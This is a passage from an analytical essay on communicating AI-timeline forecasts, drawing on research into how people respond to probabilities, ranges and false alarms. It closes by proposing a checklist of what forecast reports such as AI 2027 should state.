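Testing cushions properly would take far more cases. Halstead's change from 70% to 60% is a convenient example because both numbers are public. On the logarithmic scoring rule, the cushion lowers the score by 0.15 if AC arrives by January 2030 and raises it by 0.29 if it doesn't. It therefore improves the expected score only if the true chance of arrival by then is below about 65%, and we can't tell from one outcome whether it was. If the true chance were 60%, it would take about 130 unrelated forecasts like this, on average, for the evidence to favour 60% over 70% by 20 to 1.

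Dates have the same problem. If the invented team added a cushion by moving its whole forecast one year later, the probability for 2029 would rise from 12% to 16%. If the milestone then arrived in 2029, someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally would now put 57% on the cushioned one. An arrival in 2027 would be stronger evidence, because the original gave that year 20% and the cushioned forecast gave it 8%. The same person would then put 71% on the original. Neither result would justify a general rule about cushions.

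The seven rows in the first table of adjustments aren't independent tests, either. They all come from members of one team, who read the same evidence and share much of their modelling, and they all depend on how fast AI improves in the same few years. If progress stays fast, nearly every adjustment towards a later date will look wrong, and if it slows for a long time, they will all look right. Todd's comparison has the same problem, because one trend explains most of the misses.

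Outsiders can't run even this weak test if the forecaster doesn't publish the adjustment. Suppose a forecaster gives only a final date of 2032 and the milestone arrives in 2029. If the model's date was 2029, the adjustment added three years of error. If it was 2035, the adjustment halved the error. Other forecasters can't learn from the result unless they know which date the model gave.

In his December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he returned to that information within a few months. He kept his median at late 2029. But someone who expects new information to raise their probability of arrival by, say, 2029 should already have raised it. The following April he moved his median to mid-2028 and gave public reasons, including faster time horizon growth and the quality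 of Opus 4.6, so readers still can't tell whether the private information was any good.

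## How readers respond to probabilities and to missed dates

Publishing a forecaster's probabilities and adjustments helps only if readers can use them. Many people who defend a single headline year assume that readers can't, and those who argue for a later year assume that people stop listening after a missed date. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, mostly with official statistics and weather forecasts. For AI, there is also the public reaction after AI 2027 moved its dates later and then, a year on, much earlier.

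### Whether a range costs trust

Experts often leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether this happens. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, for example that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

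On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Trust in the people who wrote the report was almost the same with the range (4.58) as with the number alone (4.55), but fell to 4.19 with the sentence.

The table combines the four online experiments. Each entry is the difference from the figure alone, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

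| Added to the figure | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it is uncertain | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was slightly less certain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did.

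*Paper Summary*, from AI Impacts, the research group behind the large surveys of AI academics, concludes that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". It adds that people should be less confident in an uncertain number. That seems right for official statistics, and it supports publishing the probabilities.

In one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding the very wide range of 17,000 to 215,000 hardly changed their trust in the number, but giving the range without the 116,000 lowered it by about half a point out of seven. A title like "AI 2027–2047" might therefore reduce trust more than a median with a range beside it. Writing "an estimated 116,000" changed neither people's trust in the figure nor how certain they thought it was. Readers could easily overlook short hedges such as AI 2027's "best guess" in the same way.

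Halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, perhaps because they didn't know what a normal range would be. Readers of AI forecasts don't know that either, so they may react to "2027 to 2052" much as they would to "2027 to 2032".

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) found similar results with Covid-19 statistics. In the main experiment, on 10,519 people in several countries, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. A follow-up found much the same for projections of future figures, which are closer to AI timelines than unemployment counts are, because nobody can look up the date of a future AI milestone.

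### Whether people prefer a confident adviser

In the 11 studies reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 participants had to forecast an uncertain event after hearing from an adviser, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When people had to choose, most picked the adviser who included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

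Gaertig and Simmons (2023) then tested whether people follow such advice. Participants could use their own forecast or the adviser's. In all but one of the studies, they chose the adviser's more often when it came with a confidence interval (a range meant to contain the answer with a stated probability), though the difference was not always statistically significant.

These results seem to conflict with the United Nations experiment described earlier, in which most people preferred a narrow range that missed the true number to a wide one that contained it. Rude (2023) lists studies on both sides and suggests that the kind of uncertainty may explain the difference, because people distinguish between what an expert could know and what depends on chance. Anyone can look up the number of UN members, so a range of 50 to 300 looks like ignorance. A wide range for next year's share prices looks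 more reasonable. AI timelines involve both kinds of uncertainty, and a forecaster who explains why the date is hard to know may lose less credibility than one who gives only the range.

The only uncertain advice that people in these studies clearly disliked was "not sure", which is a reason to publish a number. Yudkowsky's "I don't know" may be an honest answer about timing, but it resembles the advice they disliked.

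### Decisions with and without probabilities

People can trust a forecast and still use it badly. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested this with a game about salting roads, in work published in 2012 that LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes in full. For 120 simulated winter days, 304 students at the University of Washington managed a road maintenance company. Salting cost $1,000 a day. Leaving the roads unsalted cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, when it cost $6,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above:

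1,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 17%

Every student saw a single forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100. Others got a recommendation from a computer that applied the 17% rule, although nobody told them about the rule. Students earned real money for good decisions.

| What students saw besides the temperature | Average loss per day compared with ideal decisions | Trust, out of 5 |
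|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |
| A recommendation | $293 | 2.21 |
| A percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

The percentage cut the loss by about a third, a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. These students had no special training, so this is good evidence for putting the full probabilities first. It also weakens the argument that ordinary people need an expert to turn the probabilities into one instruction, because the recommendation alone made no clear difference. On average, students stopped following it after only three days.

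But the probabilities made one kind of decision worse. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it salted less often than those who didn't, although salting was worthwhile. About twenty of the students given percentages said how high the chance had to be for them to salt. Their answers averaged 31%, nearly twice what they should have been. Of the 155 students given probabilities in either form, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

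Many arguments for preparing early for advanced AI depend on chances of about this size. The invented forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, and the $2 billion precaution discussed earlier is worth taking if that chance is above 20%. Someone who waits for a 31% chance wouldn't take it, but someone who saw only the headline "2027" might. This is the best experimental support for naming an early date. However, students who didn't see probabilities also wasted more salt. They treated the roads on 26% of the days when it wasn't worthwhile, compared with 16% for those who saw them.

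Joslyn and LeClerc also found that people took small chances more seriously when these were compared with the usual odds. In one version of the game, a 17% chance of extreme cold was presented as odds "6 times greater" than on a typical winter night. This made people more cautious, though LeClerc warns that such comparisons can make them too cautious. It would be hard to do the same for superhuman AI, because there are no long-term records from which to calculate the usual odds.

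### Words, percentages and maps that people misread

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns official probability ranges to terms such as "very likely", which means a chance of at least 90%. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and co-authors asked people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, what probabilities sentences from the panel's reports expressed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the words brought the answers closer to the official meanings and helped people tell the terms apart.

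The pattern was similar across countries and languages, which is a strong reason to state probabilities as numbers. A forecaster who writes only that a milestone is "very likely" by 2035 should expect many readers to infer a much lower probability than the forecaster intended.

Numbers can also mislead readers. In a 2020 paper in the Journal of Politics, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed forecasts of an invented election to more than 4,000 American adults. Some saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, and others saw the chance of winning. These numbers can be very different for the same race. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote has about an 87% chance of winning if the forecast's error has a standard deviation of 4.4 points. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain about the result, and some confused the two percentages. In a separate game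 in which voting cost money, people voted less when the stated chances were lopsided, but projected vote shares had no clear effect.

This supports the worry about publishing bare probabilities. AI forecasts could cause the same confusion because they also use percentages for how much work AI can do. A reader could mistake "28% by the end of 2027" for a forecast that AI will be doing 28% of all programming by then. But the study isn't evidence that a bare year is better than a probability, because vote shares tell readers how close the race is, and a bare year gives no similar information.

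Readers can also misread charts. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone wide enough to contain the path of the storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. Kenneth Broad and co-authors (2007) used newspaper coverage and public comments to study how people in Florida understood the cone during the 2004 season. Many people focused on the line down the middle, and some took the edge of the cone as the border between danger and safety. Hurricane Charley hit the coast well south of where the line pointed, but still inside the cone, and surprised many people there. The study was not an experiment, so it gives no effect size.

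An AI forecast with a median and an 80% interval has the same two features, a central line and an edge. Readers may plan for the median and treat the years outside the interval as impossible, even though the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving before the interval starts. Giving the chance of arrival by several fixed dates avoids both mistakes because that format has neither feature.

Few experiments have used forecasts about AI. In one, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed about 2,400 American adults and gave some of them a text predicting that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to when people expected AI to cause job losses, or to their support for policies such as retraining. If this result holds more widely, both kinds of strategic date would have less effect than their supporters hope. But a few paragraphs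 in a survey have much less influence than a famous scenario, and AI policymakers may pay more attention to the year than the public does.

### What false alarms do to trust

The road-salting game is also one of the few controlled tests of the "cry wolf" effect. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) set the penalty at $5,000, so salting was worthwhile above a 20% chance of freezing. Most of the students got recommendations from a computer, which was more cautious for some than for others. Half of these students also saw the chance of freezing. The table covers 60 simulated days, 18 of which were freezing.

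| Computer advised salt at a chance of | Days with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Trust with advice only, out of 6 | Trust with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

False alarms reduced trust, but not dramatically. With the two groups combined, average trust was 2.76 for the least cautious computer and 2.33 for the most cautious, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. This supports naming a later date, though false alarm rates varied only from 53% to 68%. The invented forecast gives a 72% chance that 2027 will end without the milestone, slightly above that range.

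The 40% computer had the highest trust rating, but the decisions of students who saw its advice matched that advice no more closely than the decisions of students who saw none. It also gave students no warning before 11 of the 18 freezes. A forecaster who names a very late date could similarly end up with a good reputation and little influence.

LeClerc also compared two ways of improving the 20% computer. Making it less cautious, so that it advised salt only at 30%, didn't significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing the probability next to its advice cut the average loss relative to ideal decisions from $130 a day to $71, a large effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. Students also followed the advice more closely, and their trust appeared to rise, though not quite significantly. This favours stating a probability and a recommendation separately over moving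 the date to avoid false alarms.

Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. LeClerc's review cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily were willing to evacuate again. In other studies, residents gave past false alarms as a reason for staying home, or complained that official warnings ignored their own circumstances.

The strongest field evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent local warnings that had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. These areas could differ in other ways that affect casualties, but the result suggests that repeated false alarms can lead to more deaths, even if people forgive a single one.

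### The reaction when AI 2027's dates moved

In November 2025, after Kokotajlo said his median was around 2030, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He complained that the United States had built its policy and economy around "a myth". He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods".

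The complaint, like the newspaper coverage that followed, was about a change of mind, not a missed date. If people treat every postponement as a failure, forecasters have a reason to hide their revisions.

It is harder to say how much trust the team lost. Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction" when it came out, so he had little trust to lose. Krishnan's anger would be more serious if he had relied on the forecast before. The forecast seems to have reached people near him. According to the Irish Examiner, Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview.

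Marcus also drew too strong a conclusion from the new date. He wrote that Kokotajlo now thought "we probably won't see AGI this decade", which is a fair reading of a median around 2030. But he also wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". In the forecast that Ord analysed, made a few months later, Kokotajlo still gave a 28% chance of TED-AI within that term. Readers with only two headline dates to compare could easily make the same mistake of treating an unlikely outcome as ruled out.

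The following April, when its dates moved earlier, the AI Futures Project subtitled its update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The much larger change in November 2026 was a better test of whether people had stopped listening. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the military news site Defense One, carried the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year" and reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The headline used an admission of error as a reason to take the new forecasts seriously, whereas a year earlier Marcus had used a change of date as a reason to dismiss the earlier date.

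People who follow the subject closely mostly argued about the new evidence. Mowshowitz, who thought some people were overreacting, wrote that "past predictive failures are not what is important". Tadepalli, who complained that "people are updating too quickly", raised objections about METR's data and the step from automated research to superintelligence, not about the team's earlier change of date.

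People still listened to the AI 2027 team after the postponement, which counts against the strongest claims about lost credibility. But by November 2026 other forecasters had moved in the same direction, and much of the evidence came from METR, so people could take the news seriously without trusting the team. The replies also probably leave out anyone who had stopped listening to the team in 2025.

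### When the event happens only once

Students in the salting game learned the temperature after each of their 60 or 120 decisions, so they could see that when the chance of freezing was 20%, it usually stayed above freezing but sometimes didn't. Nobody can learn this way from forecasts of superhuman AI, because it will arrive at most once. People can check a forecaster's easier predictions in the meantime, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for 2025, but these give far less practice than a winter of daily forecasts.

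LeClerc found that early inaccurate forecasts reduced students' trust in later accurate ones. Students who got 60 days of inaccurate forecasts followed by 60 days of accurate ones gave the accurate forecasts an average trust rating of 2.36 out of 5, compared with 2.86 from students who saw accurate forecasts first. They also made worse decisions with the accurate forecasts, losing $169 a day relative to ideal decisions, while the other group lost $111. Showing probabilities no longer gave students any clear advantage. If readers of AI forecasts react the same way, a bad first forecast could make later, better ones less useful. But one missed year is much less experience than 60 bad forecasts, so the effect could be much smaller.

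People may disagree about whether a date has been missed. They can check a thermometer to see whether it froze, but Mowshowitz lists six things people can mean by AI timelines, including when AI develops a particular ability, when it first affects the physical world and when humans can no longer change the outcome. Suppose that by the end of 2027 one company has automated nearly all of its AI research, but most people's jobs haven't changed. The forecasters could reasonably say they had been right about SAR, while much of the public would remember a failed prediction. We can't learn from the false-alarm experiments how trust changes when people disagree about whether the alarm was false.

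A warning about AI can also prevent the event it predicts. Salting a road doesn't change the temperature, so the students could always see whether the forecast had been right. But Lifland and colleagues called for a slowdown that their November forecast assumed wouldn't happen. If governments agree to one and 2027 passes without a SAR, anyone who remembers only the year will think the forecast was a false alarm.

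## What a forecast report should contain

Most people will see only a forecast's headline, but anyone who looks further should be able to find out what the date means and how the forecasters reached it. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and central bankers have written rules for presenting uncertain forecasts, and many of those rules would suit AI timelines.

### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

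The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors to distinguish between how probable an outcome is and how good the evidence is. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means at least 66% and "unlikely" means at most 33%. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, without percentages. Authors choose a level based on how much good evidence there is and how much experts agree.

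The panel introduced its present rules in 2010. That year the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, reviewed the panel's work and criticised the previous assessment for expressing high confidence in some claims that had little evidence and in others that were too vague to be wrong. The panel kept both scales for its sixth assessment, completed in 2023.

The same distinction would help readers of timelines. Two forecasters could both give a 50% chance of a milestone by mid-2029, one after years of work on a model and the other after an afternoon's thought. But "low confidence" is a poor way to describe the second forecast, because some readers would think it means the milestone probably won't arrive.

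A report would be clearer if it said how far its forecast might move. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 in December 2025 to mid-2028 in April 2026 and November 2027 in August. A warning in December that the date could easily move by two years within a year would have helped anyone planning around it.

### Probability words in American intelligence

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official responsible for the estimate, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

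Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, is meant to prevent this. Since 2015 it has given a percentage range for each of seven levels of probability. It also forbids analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

Probability words mean different things in different fields. A 44% chance is "unlikely" on the intelligence scale but "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's, and an 87% chance is "very likely" on the intelligence scale but only "likely" on the climate panel's. AI forecasters would do better to print the percentages, especially since experiments have found that people misread the words.

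Two of the directive's other rules are more useful for timelines. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones. A forecaster who followed the second rule would have to say how much of a change in the forecast came from new evidence and how much from a new definition, such as the switch from a Superhuman Coder to an AC.

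### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published fan charts since 1996 to stop people from treating its inflation forecast as a single exact figure. Shaded bands spread out from the central forecast, and the Bank expects inflation to fall in the darkest band 30 times out of 100 and outside the fan 10 times. MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis* notes that the central path has traditionally been the mode, so the Bank's headline forecast was a mode, like the year in AI 2027's title.

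That article reports the conclusions of Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, who reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024. He recommended scrapping the charts because they had "weak conceptual foundations" and the public paid them little attention. He wanted the Bank to rely more on scenarios, which describe what would happen if, for example, energy prices rose sharply.

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* that the Bank's fan charts "blurred past forecast errors and 'judgement'", so readers couldn't tell how much of the fan's shape came from the Bank's record and how much from its policymakers' opinions. A timeline that includes an undisclosed cushion has the same fault. They still found the inflation charts fairly well calibrated, which means that outcomes fell within the bands about as often as they should. The charts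 for economic growth were less well calibrated.

The Bank of England accepted all of Bernanke's recommendations, but 18 months later it was still publishing fan charts "for now" (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*). It had decided to calculate them from past errors alone and to describe its judgement about risks in words. This keeps the judgement separate from the past errors, though a sentence about risks is harder to grade than a lopsided fan chart.

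In April 2026 the Bank went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast. Two months later Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, responded in a speech, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argued that scenarios cannot supply a baseline probability distribution, and praised the fan chart as a reminder that single forecasts are fragile. AI 2027 supports his point, since readers who had only the scenario couldn't tell how likely it was.

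Taylor also described a problem similar to deliberately moving a date. The Bank's forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. When this assumption put forecast inflation too far from the 2% target, the committee sometimes adjusted the forecast substantially to signal what policy should be. People who read the result as a plain prediction would have been misled.

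### Showing how much each claim rests on

Luke Muehlhauser wrote the guide "Reasoning Transparency" in 2017 for Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted readers to be able to work out how far a report should change their minds. He advises writers to open with a summary that links to the details, identify the considerations that matter most to the conclusion, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support it has, such as a careful study, a quick search or a hunch.

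The guide is only advice, with no fixed scale and nobody to enforce it. But following it would have answered titotal's complaint that the AI 2027 model treated a crucial guess as exactly known. Lifland and colleagues did what the guide recommends in November 2026, when they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

### Nine things to state

These rules, and the mistakes that people have made with AI 2027, suggest a short list for a timelines report.

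| What to state | Misunderstanding it prevents |
|---|---|
| The milestone, and a test for whether it has arrived | Confusing one event with another, as Inc did when it dated the end of humanity to 2027 |
| The assumptions | Reading "if nobody slows AI down" as a forecast of what will happen |
| Whose forecast it is, with disagreements visible | Attributing Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo |
| The model output | Taking a model's date for its authors' belief |
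| The cushion, its size and the reason for it | Adding a second margin for delays the forecasters have already allowed for |
| The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | Hearing "four years" as "three to five years" |
| The chance of arrival by several fixed dates | Assuming that nothing will happen before the median |
| What kind of date the headline is | Comparing an old mode with a new median |
| The date of the forecast, with an archive of earlier ones | Quoting an old forecast as the current one |

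The milestone needs a test because some definitions depend on choices that nobody will face. For example, no company is likely to have to choose between its human engineers and its AI, so people could argue for years about whether an AC had arrived. A survey could settle the question reasonably well. OpenAI has already asked its researchers something similar, about what they would give up to keep the newest AI.

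Writing down the assumptions also lets readers find out later why a forecast failed. The Bank's inflation forecasts assume a particular path for energy prices. British inflation in late 2022 was far above the Bank's August 2021 forecast, and Taylor cites a Bank evaluation that reran the forecast with the actual energy prices and other global developments. These explained much of the error. If AI forecasters assume no slowdown and governments then impose one, critics will need to work out in the same way how much of the error came from the assumption and how much from the model.

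### The list filled in

The invented team's model gives a median of mid-2029, and the team wants to add a cushion for the possibility that the model is wrong. As in the earlier example, it gives the model 80% of the weight and a vague fallback forecast 20%. This time the fallback adds two percentage points to the chance of arrival each year instead of three, so the median moves by a year instead of ten months:

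- by the end of 2027: 0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 4% ≈ 23%
- by mid-2030: 0.8 × 60.5% + 0.2 × 9% ≈ 50%

| Item | The invented team's entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AC: a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Test | Most engineering managers at one of the three largest AI companies say so in an outside evaluator's anonymous survey |
| Assumption | Nobody deliberately slows AI development. We give this an 80% chance of holding until the end of 2027 |
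| Whose forecast | The whole team's. Members' own medians run from 2028 to 2034 |
| Model output | Median of mid-2029, with a 28% chance by the end of 2027 |
| Cushion | One year at the median, because we see a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong |
| Percentiles | 10th: March 2027. 50th: mid-2030. 90th: after 2035, if ever |
| Chance by the end of each year | 2026: 7%. 2027: 23%. 2030: 54%. 2035: 74% |
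| Kind of headline date | Median of our final forecast. The most likely single year is 2027, at 16% |
| Date and archive | 1 January 2026, first version. We will keep it online when we replace it |

The headline could be "50% chance that AI automates coding by mid-2030, and 23% by the end of 2027". A line below it would give the date of the forecast and say that it assumes no slowdown.

Readers can use the table to estimate the probability without that assumption. Multiplying the 23% by the 80% chance that the assumption holds gives about 18%. The full estimate should be slightly higher, because AC could arrive despite a slowdown.

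Putting the probability in the headline matters because even careful readers shorten forecasts when they repeat them. Tadepalli correctly reported that the AI Futures Project gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but wrote in the next sentence, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." The project's own title had given much the same impression. A newspaper might cut the invented team's headline to "AI to automate coding by 2030", which is too confident but gives a year close to the median.

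### How the AI Futures Project compares

The AI Futures Project already publishes most of what is on the list, and more than many organisations that make predictions about AI. It gives a separate forecast for each author, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues showed these dates for an AC side by side:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
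| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The November update has since replaced these forecasts. The three forecasters nearly agreed about how soon an AC could arrive, and all thought it worth preparing for one in 2027, but they disagreed widely about how late it could be, which a joint figure would have hidden. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland gave only a little over 50%.

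Publishing separate forecasts also exposes lasting disagreements. One reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI hadn't moved closer together over the past couple of years, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Another commenter thought that a group trying to reach the public should probably have a simpler, unified message. A report can give a unified message and still show the disagreements by putting the joint forecast in the headline and the separate ones directly below it.

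Central bankers have had a similar argument. Aikman and Barwell (2026), summarising reactions to Bernanke's review, report discussion of whether the Bank of England should copy the Federal Reserve's "dot plot", which shows each policymaker's interest rate forecast as an anonymous dot. Instead, Dhami and colleagues announced that from November 2025 the minutes of each Bank meeting would give every member space to explain their own views. Names are useful for AI timelines too, because journalists will attribute an anonymous forecast to the most famous author.

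The project handled its assumptions less well until August. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns from causes other than technical difficulty, such as government intervention. Lifland and colleagues admitted that in practice they hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and that some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that all their forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

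This was an improvement, but it can't make the older forecasts fully comparable. If one author had allowed for regulation and another hadn't, part of the gap between their dates came from different assumptions about politics. The wording has also varied since. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A financial crash that stopped companies from buying chips would probably violate the August assumption but not the November one.

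The project archives its forecasts well. Each saved forecast has its own web page, with the forecaster's name and the date in the address, so the November update could link to Kokotajlo's exact August forecast. The project also marks later additions to its posts. In July it added a dated note to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the pace of progress now looked more like 75% than 65%.

Keeping the links on old pages up to date is harder. On the front page of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues link to their "latest forecasts", but months after the April update the link still led to a forecast from January. Kokotajlo's AC median in that forecast was more than a year later than his current one. A permanent address that always shows the newest forecast would prevent this.

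### What the list costs

Full documentation takes time. Lifland and colleagues said their second-quarter update came out in mid-August partly because they needed time to implement and document changes to the model. In November they thought the news was too urgent to wait for that work. But the completed table above is short, and forecasters with a model already have most of the numbers in it, so they could publish the table on the first day and the documentation later.

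False precision is a more serious problem. Lifland's 90th percentile of October 2070 comes from a smooth curve drawn by a computer, and nobody has evidence that separates it from October 2069. A table full of such figures can make guesswork look like measurement. Forecasters could help by giving months only for the next few years, single years for the rest of the decade, and decades after that, so that Lifland's entry would read "around 2070". The exact figures could stay in the archive for anyone who wants to grade them. Near-term probabilities need less rounding, since the whole effect of the invented team's cushion on 2027 is the difference between 23% and 28%.

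Few people will read most of the entries. Bernanke made the same complaint about fan charts, and newspapers ignored the AI Futures Project's published distributions in January 2026. The Bank responds by writing separately for different audiences, with a short summary of each decision, an overview of the analysis behind it and a long report. A timelines report could do the same, with the headline for the public, the table for journalists and officials, and the model for other forecasters.

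Parts of a report that few people will read can still be worth publishing. Very few people ran the code behind AI 2027's forecast, but titotal did, and the corrections benefited everyone who used the model. The size of a cushion is also worth publishing. Most readers will skip it, but a journalist comparing two forecasts needs it to tell whether the evidence changed or the forecasters became more cautious.
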